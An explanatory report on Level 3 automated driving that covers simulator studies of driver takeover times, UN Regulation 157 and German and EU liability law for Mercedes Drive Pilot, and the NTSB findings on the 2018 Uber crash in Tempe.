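The second experiment put obstacles in the car's path, including crashed cars, police operations and roadworks. Twenty-nine drivers received a visual warning 7 seconds before the car would have hit something. When they responded, they took 2.7 seconds on average, almost the same as in the meta-analysis. But they missed 18 of roughly 230 requests, about one in thirteen, and the simulated car had to brake by itself. The average excludes these misses. Counting each as 7 seconds would raise it only to about 3.0 seconds, so even a corrected average would barely reflect them.

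Drivers missed 15 requests shown on a tablet to the right of the steering wheel and only 3 shown in their line of sight on the windscreen. More time would not necessarily have helped a driver who had not seen the warning. Gomaa and colleagues also found that drivers responded about half a second later in the faster rural scenes than in the slower urban ones, but missed fewer requests in the rural scenes. A design that shortens the average response time may therefore do little to reduce the number of missed requests.

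### What happens after the first input

Most takeover experiments measure the time until the driver first steers or brakes. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) started timing at that point. Thirty-eight licensed drivers, with an average age of 28, used a high-fidelity simulator at Villanova University in Pennsylvania. A recorded voice asked them to take control because of either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped or a stationary vehicle blocking the left lane. Before the request, drivers either had no other task, held a conversation, or performed a memory task that involved recalling items heard two steps earlier. Every driver faced all six combinations of hazard and task condition.

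The researchers timed the manoeuvre from the first use of a control until the driver had stopped, changed lane or passed the hazard. With no secondary task, it lasted about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the stationary vehicle. Drivers also braked harder for the pedestrian, at 3.3 metres per second squared on average compared with 2.1. Neither secondary task reliably changed how long the manoeuvre took.

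This result weakens the idea that a regulator could make takeovers safe mainly by restricting what people do behind the wheel. The memory task may not have been a strong test, though, because participants rated the takeovers that followed it as less demanding than those with no task. Also, neither task required them to look at a screen.

Azimi and colleagues' figures cover the period after a driver first responds, not the time taken to respond, so they do not contradict the 2.7-second average. A driver who touches the brake three seconds after a request may still be dealing with the hazard ten or fifteen seconds later, which matters for any legal grace period that ends soon after the request.

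### Takeovers after 20 monotonous minutes

The drivers in most of these experiments had been busy, but a person in a Level 3 car may instead have sat through a long, dull stretch of motorway. Such boredom can make people sleepy even if they set out well rested. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, included this effect in an experiment at a university in Chengdu, China.

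The researchers tested whether a peppermint scent could support a beep that signalled drivers to take over. They recruited 18 people with an average age of 23. In each session, the simulated car drove itself at 90 km/h for 20 minutes on a road with no other traffic, and participants only had to keep a basic watch on the road. After a further two to four minutes, varied so that participants could not predict the moment, the beep signalled them to take over because a stationary vehicle was blocking the lane. The researchers compared the beep alone with scent released at the same time and scent released three seconds earlier.

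Participants rated their own sleepiness on a scale from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (extremely sleepy). The average rose from about 3.7 at the start of a session to 5.9 just before the request.

| Reminder | Average takeover time | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Beep alone | 3.8 seconds | 6 of 12 |
| Beep and scent together | 3.2 seconds | 7 of 13 |
| Scent three seconds before the beep | 2.1 seconds | 3 of 8 |

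These times are well within the normal range for takeover experiments, yet 16 of the 33 takeovers ended in a collision. Participants rated the beep with simultaneous scent as the most effective reminder, but the group that received it had the highest share of crashes.

The experiment can't show that fatigue caused the crashes, because Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of alert drivers. They also do not report how many seconds of warning the beep gave before the car reached the stationary vehicle. If the warning was very short, alert drivers might have crashed too. They lost 21 of the 54 planned trials to equipment problems, and 7 of the remaining 33 have no recorded takeover time. The groups are too small to rank the three reminders, and the researchers treat their results as ideas for further testing.

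Sleeping drivers are a harder case still. SAE International's fallback user must be receptive to a takeover request, which rules out sleeping, but people can doze off without meaning to. In the simulator experiment behind *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, some participants were allowed to sleep in a seat reclined to 45 degrees. To request a takeover, the car raised the seat and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds, then came to a standstill if they had not taken over. This warning was three times as long as the one in UN Regulation 157. The researchers chose 30 seconds for their experiment, so its use there does not establish that it is enough.

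### How far the car travels

The faster a car is moving, the farther it travels during a warning of a given length. In 10 seconds, it covers about 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

| Time | Where the figure comes from | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds | Average takeover time across 129 studies | 45 m | 98 m |
| 7 seconds | A common warning time in experiments | 117 m | 253 m |
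| 10 seconds | UN Regulation 157 | 167 m | 361 m |
| 19.79 seconds | Slowest average in any of the 129 studies | 330 m | 715 m |
| 25.7 seconds | Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried takeovers | 428 m | 928 m |

If a Level 3 car gives a 10-second warning of an obstacle and holds its speed, an average driver responds after 2.72 seconds, with 121 metres left before the obstacle at 60 km/h or 263 metres at 130 km/h. Fairly gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, stops the car in 46 metres from the lower speed and 217 metres from the higher one, so the average driver can stop comfortably in both cases.

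A slower driver may not be able to stop in time. In a 2015 experiment by Melcher and colleagues with a 10-second warning, the median response took 3.5 seconds and the slowest took 6.7. At 60 km/h, the slowest driver would have 55 metres left, just enough for a gentle stop. At 130 km/h, only 119 metres would remain, and the driver would have to brake at about 5.5 metres per second squared. That is close to the average peak braking in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where half the drivers crashed. The calculation assumes that people respond as quickly at 130 km/h as they did at 100 km/h in Melcher and colleagues' experiment, and that they brake as soon as they respond, without first checking what is behind.

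At 130 km/h, the driver who took 25.7 seconds to respond would travel more than half a kilometre after a 10-second warning ran out. The drivers in that experiment had no reason to hurry, however, and many slow responses may have been a choice. Still, a system has to do something when the time runs out. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate from earlier traffic modelling that, with a fixed allowance such as 10 seconds, between 7.7 and 16.2 per cent of takeovers would end with the car braking to a stop by itself. Those percentages depend on an assumed spread of reaction times, but the missed requests in Saarbrücken suggest that they are plausible.

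The distances also show how far ahead a system must detect that it is reaching its limits. A car that follows a map can identify a motorway exit a kilometre in advance. For vanishing lane markings, the carmaker's engineer quoted earlier estimated 50 to 120 metres, which a car travelling at 130 km/h covers in 1.4 to 3.3 seconds. Some drivers would take longer than that to respond.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports even shorter warnings from tests in which researchers drove two real cars into situations their automated steering could not handle. One car issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before, and hardly anyone can respond that quickly. Whatever level of automation such cars belong to, drivers have a time budget only if the system detects the problem early enough.

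### Simulators, volunteers and expected alarms

It would be unethical to send an inattentive driver towards a real lorry at 130 km/h, so researchers study emergencies mostly in simulators and use real roads mainly for low-risk takeovers. Volunteers in a simulator know that a crash will hurt nobody, and may respond less urgently than they would on a road. They are also often young, with an average age below 30 in all the 2025 and 2026 experiments described above that report it. Wang and colleagues rightly screened their volunteers for colds, alcohol and medication that affects alertness, but some people drive with a cold, after drinking or on such medication.

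Volunteers also expect the takeover request. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each driver went through nine takeovers, and every request came between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation switched on. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study that gave drivers 8 seconds, participants heard an explanation of Level 3 beforehand and practised switching the system on and off. Someone who has owned a Level 3 car for months without an urgent request may need a moment to recall what it means.

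These limits bias the results in different directions. The lack of danger may slow volunteers down, while practice and expectation probably speed them up. The second effect seems more worrying for anyone setting a rule, because it may leave the slowest drivers out of the data.

### One fixed warning time or an adaptive one

Recommended warning times vary about as much as the measurements. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the suggested warning ranges from 5 to 15 seconds. In one study, older people preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one. Another research team judged 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. The introduction to *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* describes the best warning time as still under considerable debate, and the paper's own experiment used 7 seconds.

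Liang and colleagues argue against requiring a very long warning for everyone, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that takeovers improve as the warning lengthens, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. The initial improvement is well supported. The proposed decline is mostly in comfort and efficiency, and they call for experiments to measure it.

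Their alternative is to adapt the warning to the driver and the situation, using a simple sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The *takeover buffer* is the time a driver has left, after responding to a warning, to understand the scene and manoeuvre. In the tabulated experiments, the recommended warning time works out to an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus a buffer of 6 seconds, so most of it is for what the driver does after first responding. One team tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below its chosen limit.

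Suppose a car's cameras show that the driver is looking at the road in light traffic. The car might predict a response in 2 seconds, add a 5-second buffer and give a 7-second warning. If the same driver is typing a message in heavy traffic, the car might predict 4 seconds, add a 9-second buffer and give a 13-second warning. A fixed 10-second rule would give the driver more time than needed in the first case and too little in the second.

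The main difficulty is predicting how a driver will respond. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals reliably show whether someone is physically ready, but cameras that track attention are less proven, and wearable devices that estimate mental state are less proven still. Gomaa and colleagues recorded brain activity to estimate how hard their drivers were working, but concluded that the movements of driving disturbed the signal too much for the method to be useful. A system that mistakes a drowsy driver for an alert one would shorten the warning, even though drowsy drivers need more time.

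Adapting the warning time to the driver also works well only when the system can choose when to warn, as it can before a motorway exit on a map. When an obstacle appears suddenly, the car can only warn at once. It could prepare for that case by slowing down as the driver becomes less ready to take over. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. At 60 km/h, the same distance would take almost 22 seconds.

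The experiments support a fixed minimum warning time, which an authority can test and a manufacturer can design to, as long as the car gives a longer warning when it can and stops safely when nobody responds. Without those conditions, a minimum would protect the average driver but might not give slower drivers enough time, because the experiments do not show that any single figure is enough for every driver, speed and hazard.

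Adaptive warnings would give the parties in court more to dispute. Liang and colleagues note that if the warning was too short, a crash may be the fault of the system's design rather than the driver. If the warning was generous, the manufacturer can argue that the driver was negligent, and the driver can reply that they had learned to relax after months of generous warnings. A court applying a fixed rule needs to know when the request came and when the driver responded, but with adaptive warnings it would also need a record of the car's prediction about that driver and the evidence behind it.

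## Mercedes Drive Pilot under German law

Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz developed for slow motorway traffic. While it drives, the person behind the wheel may read a book, surf the internet or watch television, according to Mercedes-Benz's page on the legal framework, last updated in May 2024. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved the system in late 2021, and Mercedes began selling it in 2022 as an option on the S-Class and electric EQS saloons. Self Drive News' *A system for conditionally automated driving can be ordered* reproduces the launch statement, in which Mercedes called itself the first manufacturer to put a Level 3 system with internationally valid certification into series production.

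UN Regulation 157 set the conditions for approving Drive Pilot. The German Road Traffic Act governs what the driver may do while using it and, together with product liability law, who pays after a crash. The regulation and the Act divide the work between driver and system slightly differently.

### Approval under UN Regulation 157

The regulation covers *automated lane keeping systems*, which hold a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without driver input. The original version took effect on 22 January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. An amendment in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

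The United Nations' amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows a system to exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing the car to a stop after an unanswered takeover request. Drive Pilot was initially limited to 60 km/h in Germany, but in December 2024 the authority approved a version for speeds up to 95 km/h.

The system is off whenever the car starts, and the driver has to switch it on deliberately. The system may activate only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. It must have passed its self-check, with no fault that affects safe operation, and the data recorder must be working. The weather must be suitable, and the road must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, which in practice means a motorway. If any of these conditions stops being met during the drive, the system must normally issue a takeover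 request at once.

A driver can count as available without watching the road. The car monitors the driver for signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two of these signs have separately confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, and if the driver does nothing for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. Leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the belt also triggers a takeover request. The regulation requires this monitoring, which is optional under the SAE standard.

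If a driver falls asleep at 60 km/h and the manufacturer uses the full time the regulation allows for each step, 30 seconds pass before the car reacts, another 15 before the takeover request and at least 10 more before the car begins to stop. In those 55 seconds, the car travels about 900 metres with nobody ready to drive. A camera that detects closed eyes could shorten the initial 30-second delay considerably, and the regulation lets the system declare a driver unavailable at any time.

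### The takeover request and the 10-second wait

The system must recognise every situation in which it has to hand back control. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the takeover request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver ignores it. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the request must come as soon as the system detects the problem.

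A request to take over driving combines a visible signal with a sound or a physical cue, such as a vibration. It must become more insistent within four seconds, and must then include a physical cue if the car is moving. Entertainment on the car's own screens must stop immediately, but a film on the driver's phone can keep playing.

If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car begins to stop on its own, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. Until then, the system must keep driving. It may slow down, but it normally may not come to a standstill unless something is in the way.

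The driver may have less warning of a collision than these 10 seconds. The regulation requires the system itself to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which it operates. Its sensors need a range of only 46 metres at 60 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h, which the car covers in 2.8 and 4.2 seconds. A system with that minimum range could not give 10 seconds' notice of a broken-down lorry, so it has to brake without waiting for the driver. The slow responses in the takeover experiments are therefore less alarming for a car that meets this rule than for one that relies on the driver to avoid the lorry.

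The regulation partly distinguishes between touching the controls and understanding the road. If a driver responds to a request to take over only by taking hold of the wheel, the system stays on until the car confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Steering firmly, or braking while holding the wheel, also ends the automated drive. The car may not then switch automatically to a driver assistance mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. The driver gets the whole driving task back, which avoids an unannounced change from Level 3 to Level 2.

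When the car stops by itself, it switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It must stop in the place that offers "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances". Those circumstances include system failures, so the rule resembles Smith's attainable minimal risk condition rather than his expected one. A car that has lost the sensors it needs to reach the hard shoulder can comply by stopping in its lane.

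### The exception for severe failures

The car may begin its stop without the 10-second wait if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, such as a loss of power, brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures will trigger an immediate stop.

After a severe failure, the system may be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still "aim at enabling a safe transition of control back to the driver". A car approved under Regulation 157 has to stop without help when the driver ignores an ordinary request to take over, but after a severe failure it may depend on the driver. That dependence is a major reason the car is Level 3 rather than Level 4. It also means that a driver absorbed in a film has no guaranteed minimum time to take over after such a failure.

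### The data recorder

Every car with such a system must have a recorder that logs when the system goes on or off and how the driver switched it off. It also logs each takeover request and its cause, each emergency manoeuvre, each stop the car begins by itself, any collision it detects and any severe failure. The entries must survive a crash of a defined severity.

A court can use this log to establish whether the system was driving. It is less helpful for judging whether the driver responded quickly enough, because most drivers take over within a few seconds and the log's timestamps need only be accurate to within one second. The order of events must still be clear. The log does not have to record where the driver was looking, and speed data comes from a separate crash recorder, if the car has one.

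### A legal driver who may look away

Germany legalised Level 3 driving before any UN rule for it existed. In June 2017 it amended its Road Traffic Act to let drivers transfer control to "highly or fully automated" systems (Library of Congress, 2021). It took years for such a car to appear. In an evaluation published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, the government reported that no such vehicle was yet on German roads and that it knew of no applications for type approval.

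The German terms are easy to confuse with SAE International's. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), "highly or fully automated" driving in the Act covers only SAE Level 3, whereas "high automation" in the SAE standard is Level 4. A government bill of January 2026 proposed replacing the German phrase with "automated driving".

Under the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, originally 1909), anyone who activates a system like Drive Pilot and uses it to control the car remains the driver, even when not steering. SAE International would call the same person a fallback user and attribute the driving task to the system. Because German law always treats a Level 3 car as having a human driver, a dispute over a crash is about what that driver was obliged to do.

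The driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must remain ready to perceive what is necessary to resume driving. The Act requires them to take over without delay when the system requests it. They must also take over if they recognise, or should recognise from "obvious circumstances", that the conditions for the system's intended use no longer hold.

A further amendment in 2021 allowed driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas, which corresponds to Level 4. Such a vehicle must detect its own limits and, when it reaches them, bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. This sounds stricter than the UN wording, although a manufacturer could still argue that a lost sensor limited what was possible. A technical supervisor can authorise manoeuvres or switch the system off, but need not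 watch the whole journey. Drive Pilot remained under the 2017 rules because it needed a driver.

### How "obvious circumstances" bring back a duty to watch

The clause could apply in heavy rain. Suppose a downpour begins while Drive Pilot is driving in a traffic jam, and the system fails to recognise that the weather has become unsuitable and issue a takeover request. Under Regulation 157, the system was responsible for recognising the problem. Under the Road Traffic Act, the driver may also have been obliged to act, because anyone in the car could hear the rain. If the car then crashes, the manufacturer can cite the driver's duty to act, and the driver can respond that the system should have requested a takeover.

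Roadworks are a harder case, because a driver has to look up to see them. If "obvious" means obvious to a person watching the road, the driver has to keep glancing up and gains little from the right to turn away. If it means obvious to a person who is reading or watching a film, the clause covers only signs that such a person would still notice, such as heavy rain, a violent pull to one side or other drivers sounding their horns.

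The narrower reading fits the Act better, since the same section expressly allows the driver to turn away. Even so, a driver who notices the first sign of trouble must look up and judge whether the system should still be driving, instead of waiting for a takeover request. That judgement requires some knowledge of the system's operating domain. The law firm Gleiss Lutz accordingly describes the driver's obligations here as "duties to monitor the vehicle".

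The clause is also broader than the SAE standard's duty to react to evident vehicle failures, because it covers any condition of intended use, including weather and road type.

Critics raised these problems before the law passed. In a 2017 document published by the Bundestag, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, objected that the bill shifted the remaining risks heavily onto the driver. It called for a thorough revision. *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), a position paper by the consumer federation vzbv, criticized the bill for defining neither a timely takeover request nor intended use. The federation wanted the law to require technical measures to ensure that drivers used the systems as intended.

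Regulation 157 later addressed part of that criticism. A compliant system may switch on only where its conditions are met, and it must ordinarily wait 10 seconds before it begins to stop. The driver's separate duty matters mainly when those technical safeguards fail, which is also when the driver has the least reason to expect trouble.

### Who pays after a crash

Section 7 of the Act makes the owner strictly liable, so an injured person can usually recover money without settling these questions, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that the 2017 amendment doubled the maximum liability for personal injury in highly and fully automated driving to €10 million.

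The driver can also be liable under section 18 of the Road Traffic Act, but only for fault. The Act presumes fault, so the driver has to disprove it. A Level 3 driver would try to show that the system was on, that it did not request a takeover and that there was no obvious reason to intervene.

The table applies these rules to three crashes. The outcomes are inferences from the legislation and do not come from decided cases.

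| What happened | Owner | Driver | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system hits a motorcyclist without issuing a request, and nothing seemed wrong beforehand | Liable without fault | Can probably disprove fault | Liable if the crash resulted from a defect |
| The system keeps driving in a downpour and crashes without issuing a request | Liable without fault | May fail to disprove fault | May also be liable, because the system should have recognised the rain |
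| The driver ignores a request, the car stops in its lane and another car hits it | Liable without fault, perhaps with a share for the other car | Probably at fault | Probably not liable if the request and the stop were adequate |

In the downpour, the owner's insurer would pay the victim and might then try to recover the money from Mercedes. The parliamentary research service considers the largest remaining liability problem to be how responsibility is divided between insurers and manufacturers and how German liability law fits with the new European rules on artificial intelligence.

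Someone injured while using Drive Pilot is in a weaker legal position than an injured pedestrian. The owner's strict liability does not cover a person who was operating the vehicle, and German law still treats the Level 3 user as the driver. A driver hurt by a faulty system would normally have to claim against the manufacturer and prove a defect.

Section 63a requires the car to store its position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system issues a takeover request or a technical fault occurs, as the German motoring club ADAC explains in *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen*. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash. ADAC objected that the rules had not settled where the data should be kept or how people entitled to it would get access. This is a serious gap for a driver who must disprove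 fault, because the log may be their best evidence that the system was in control.

The Act requires much more data from driverless vehicles than from Level 3 cars, even though a driver and a manufacturer are more likely to blame each other at Level 3. Owners of driverless vehicles must store thirteen categories of information, including speed, acceleration, weather and commands sent from outside the vehicle, on occasions such as crashes and near misses.

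### What Mercedes said about accepting liability

In March 2022, news outlets reported that Mercedes would accept responsibility for Drive Pilot crashes, but they differed on which crashes this covered. Jack Quick's *Mercedes accepts legal liability for Level 3 Drive Pilot system* gave the broadest version, reporting that the company would take "full legal responsibility" while the system was active, whether or not the driver was paying attention. *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System* (Hope, 2022) described a narrower commitment to accept blame if a fault in the system caused the accident. WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology* likewise limited the commitment to crashes caused by technological malfunctions.

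Mercedes states on its legal page that "liability depends on the individual case". It says that a driver who neglects their duty of care and causes an accident is liable, together with the owner. The manufacturer "may be liable for damage caused by a product defect", which Mercedes says "applies to both automated and conventional vehicles".

As worded, Mercedes's promise adds little to what German law already imposed on it. The publicity may still have had some practical value, since a company that has told customers they may watch films would find it awkward to blame one for doing so. But a driver who ignored a takeover request or missed an obvious downpour could not safely rely on the headlines. The promise depends on the system being at fault, which the parties to a difficult case would dispute.

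### The withdrawal of Level 3 cars

Mercedes and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would remove their approved Level 3 systems from new cars, citing high costs and low demand, according to the parliamentary research service. Both had done so by the end of the year. BMW had offered its system, Personal Pilot L3, in the 7 Series since 2024. The service found that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had reached German roads in significant numbers.

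Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class, launched in January 2026, and later out of the revised EQS. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, told journalists that the system had been of limited practical use and that being first to launch a technology did not guarantee that it met customers' needs. His remarks appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”!奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), which put the price of the option at €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and the American subscription at $2,500 a year. The system worked mainly in motorway congestion, in daylight and good weather, on mapped roads. The permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles also excluded city streets, construction zones, and heavy rain or fog.

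The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can change lanes, turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights in cities as well as on motorways. Tim Stevens (2026), in *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, presented it as another step towards self-driving, but legally it is a step back from Drive Pilot. As a Level 2 system, it leaves more of the responsibility with the driver, even though it handles far more kinds of driving.

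Drive Pilot used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, while the new S-Class relies on up to 10 cameras, 5 radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Mercedes now plans to skip Level 3 and move to Level 4. It is testing S-Class robotaxis in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese company Momenta, and Burzer expects Level 4 production cars only after 2030.

Honda had reached the market before either German company. In Japan in March 2021, it began leasing 100 Legend saloons with Traffic Jam Pilot, a Level 3 system that the government had approved. Honda stopped building the Legend around the beginning of 2022, as it wound down car production at the factory that made it.

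Neither Mercedes nor BMW gave liability as a reason for its decision, but the rules may still have contributed to the weak business case. According to the German studies and companies that the parliamentary researchers surveyed, the main obstacle to selling Level 3 and 4 systems profitably was the lack of internationally harmonised laws and technical standards. The UN regulations of 2026 are meant to reduce this problem. Cars already sold with Drive Pilot may remain in use for years, so the German rules on the driver's duties will continue to matter.

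### Software and proof under the new EU directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Level 3 cars that Mercedes and BMW sold before then generally remain under the older rules, which require the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. The new directive will matter more for any later Level 3 car and for the Level 2 systems that have replaced Drive Pilot.

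The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it is built into a car or supplied separately. The company that makes a defective software component can be liable alongside the carmaker. Some digital services also count as components, such as a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. An error in the live data that an automated car relies on could therefore lead to a product liability claim.

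Software can also become defective after the sale. Under the older rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, if the cause was within the manufacturer's control. If an update made a Level 3 system slower to recognise roadworks, the carmaker could not escape liability by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory.

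The injured person still has to prove a defect, but the directive makes this easier. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the injured person shows an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm they suffered.

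Regulation 157 could supply such a requirement. Suppose the log shows that a car began to stop itself six seconds after a takeover request, with no severe failure, and another vehicle then hit the car. The early stop would breach the 10-second rule, and the injured person could argue that the court should presume a defect. The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption, for example by proving that the recorder had missed a severe failure.

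Another presumption applies to technically complex cases. If proving a defect or its causal role would be excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Few claimants could explain why an automated driving system misread a scene, so this rule may be important for Level 3 cars.

Under the directive, the effect of a driver's carelessness on the manufacturer's liability depends on who was hurt. If a defective system and an inattentive driver together injure a pedestrian, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the pedestrian because the driver was also at fault, although it may seek a contribution from the driver afterwards. If the driver is the injured person, a court may reduce or refuse compensation because of the driver's own fault. A driver who missed an "obvious" downpour could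 therefore lose some or all of the compensation that a pedestrian injured by the same defect would receive in full.

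## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and proposals for dividing the blame

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing for driverless use struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with an automated vehicle. A backup driver sat behind the wheel to watch for the system's mistakes. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company. Legal scholars have used the case to argue about how the law should divide fault between a person and an automated driving system.

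The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents to find their causes. It does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

### What the software detected

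Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a 2017 Volvo XC90. The system did the whole driving task, but only on routes Uber had mapped. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and the street lights were on. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software registered | What the car or the backup driver did |
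|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph (71 km/h) | Radar detects Herzberg as a vehicle, not in the car's path | The driver has just looked down |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | An unknown, stationary object | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either stationary or moving along the next lane | No response |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | A bicycle, first stationary and then moving along the next lane | No response |
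| 1.5 | 44 mph | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The system holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | 43 mph | No change | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | No change | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph (63 km/h) | No change | The driver turns the wheel |

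The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a crash required braking harder or more abruptly than the design allowed, the software suppressed braking while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began. If a crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, but it would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

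The design limit on braking was 7 metres per second squared. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking at that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car from 43 to about 18 mph, if the brakes had reached full force at once. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

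The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both standard Level 0 features, might have saved Herzberg, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own systems active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre got a similar result on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

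### What the backup driver was doing

The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was a trained Uber employee who had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber's rules prohibited her from using a phone and required her to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

Video from inside the car showed that the safety operator spent 34 per cent of the time it was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash and on the stretch of road where the crash happened. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB concluded that she had put her personal phone at the bottom of the console, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she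 had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no activity.

The car was leaving a bend as it approached Herzberg, so even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The average response in the takeover experiments was 2.72 seconds, so a careful supervisor would probably have had enough time to respond, but little to spare.

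### The causes the board named

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its backup drivers, and inadequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

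Uber had reason to know that its backup drivers might not watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its rule on phone use, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. But supervisors rarely checked the videos of drivers, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed those of the driver in the Tempe crash. In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

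After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### Why the car's level is disputable

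Under the SAE standard, the designer's intent determines a system's level of automation. The NTSB judged the intent to be Level 4, because Uber was developing the system to drive itself on mapped routes. But on the night of the crash, safety depended on a person watching the road throughout, which is the driver's role at Level 2.

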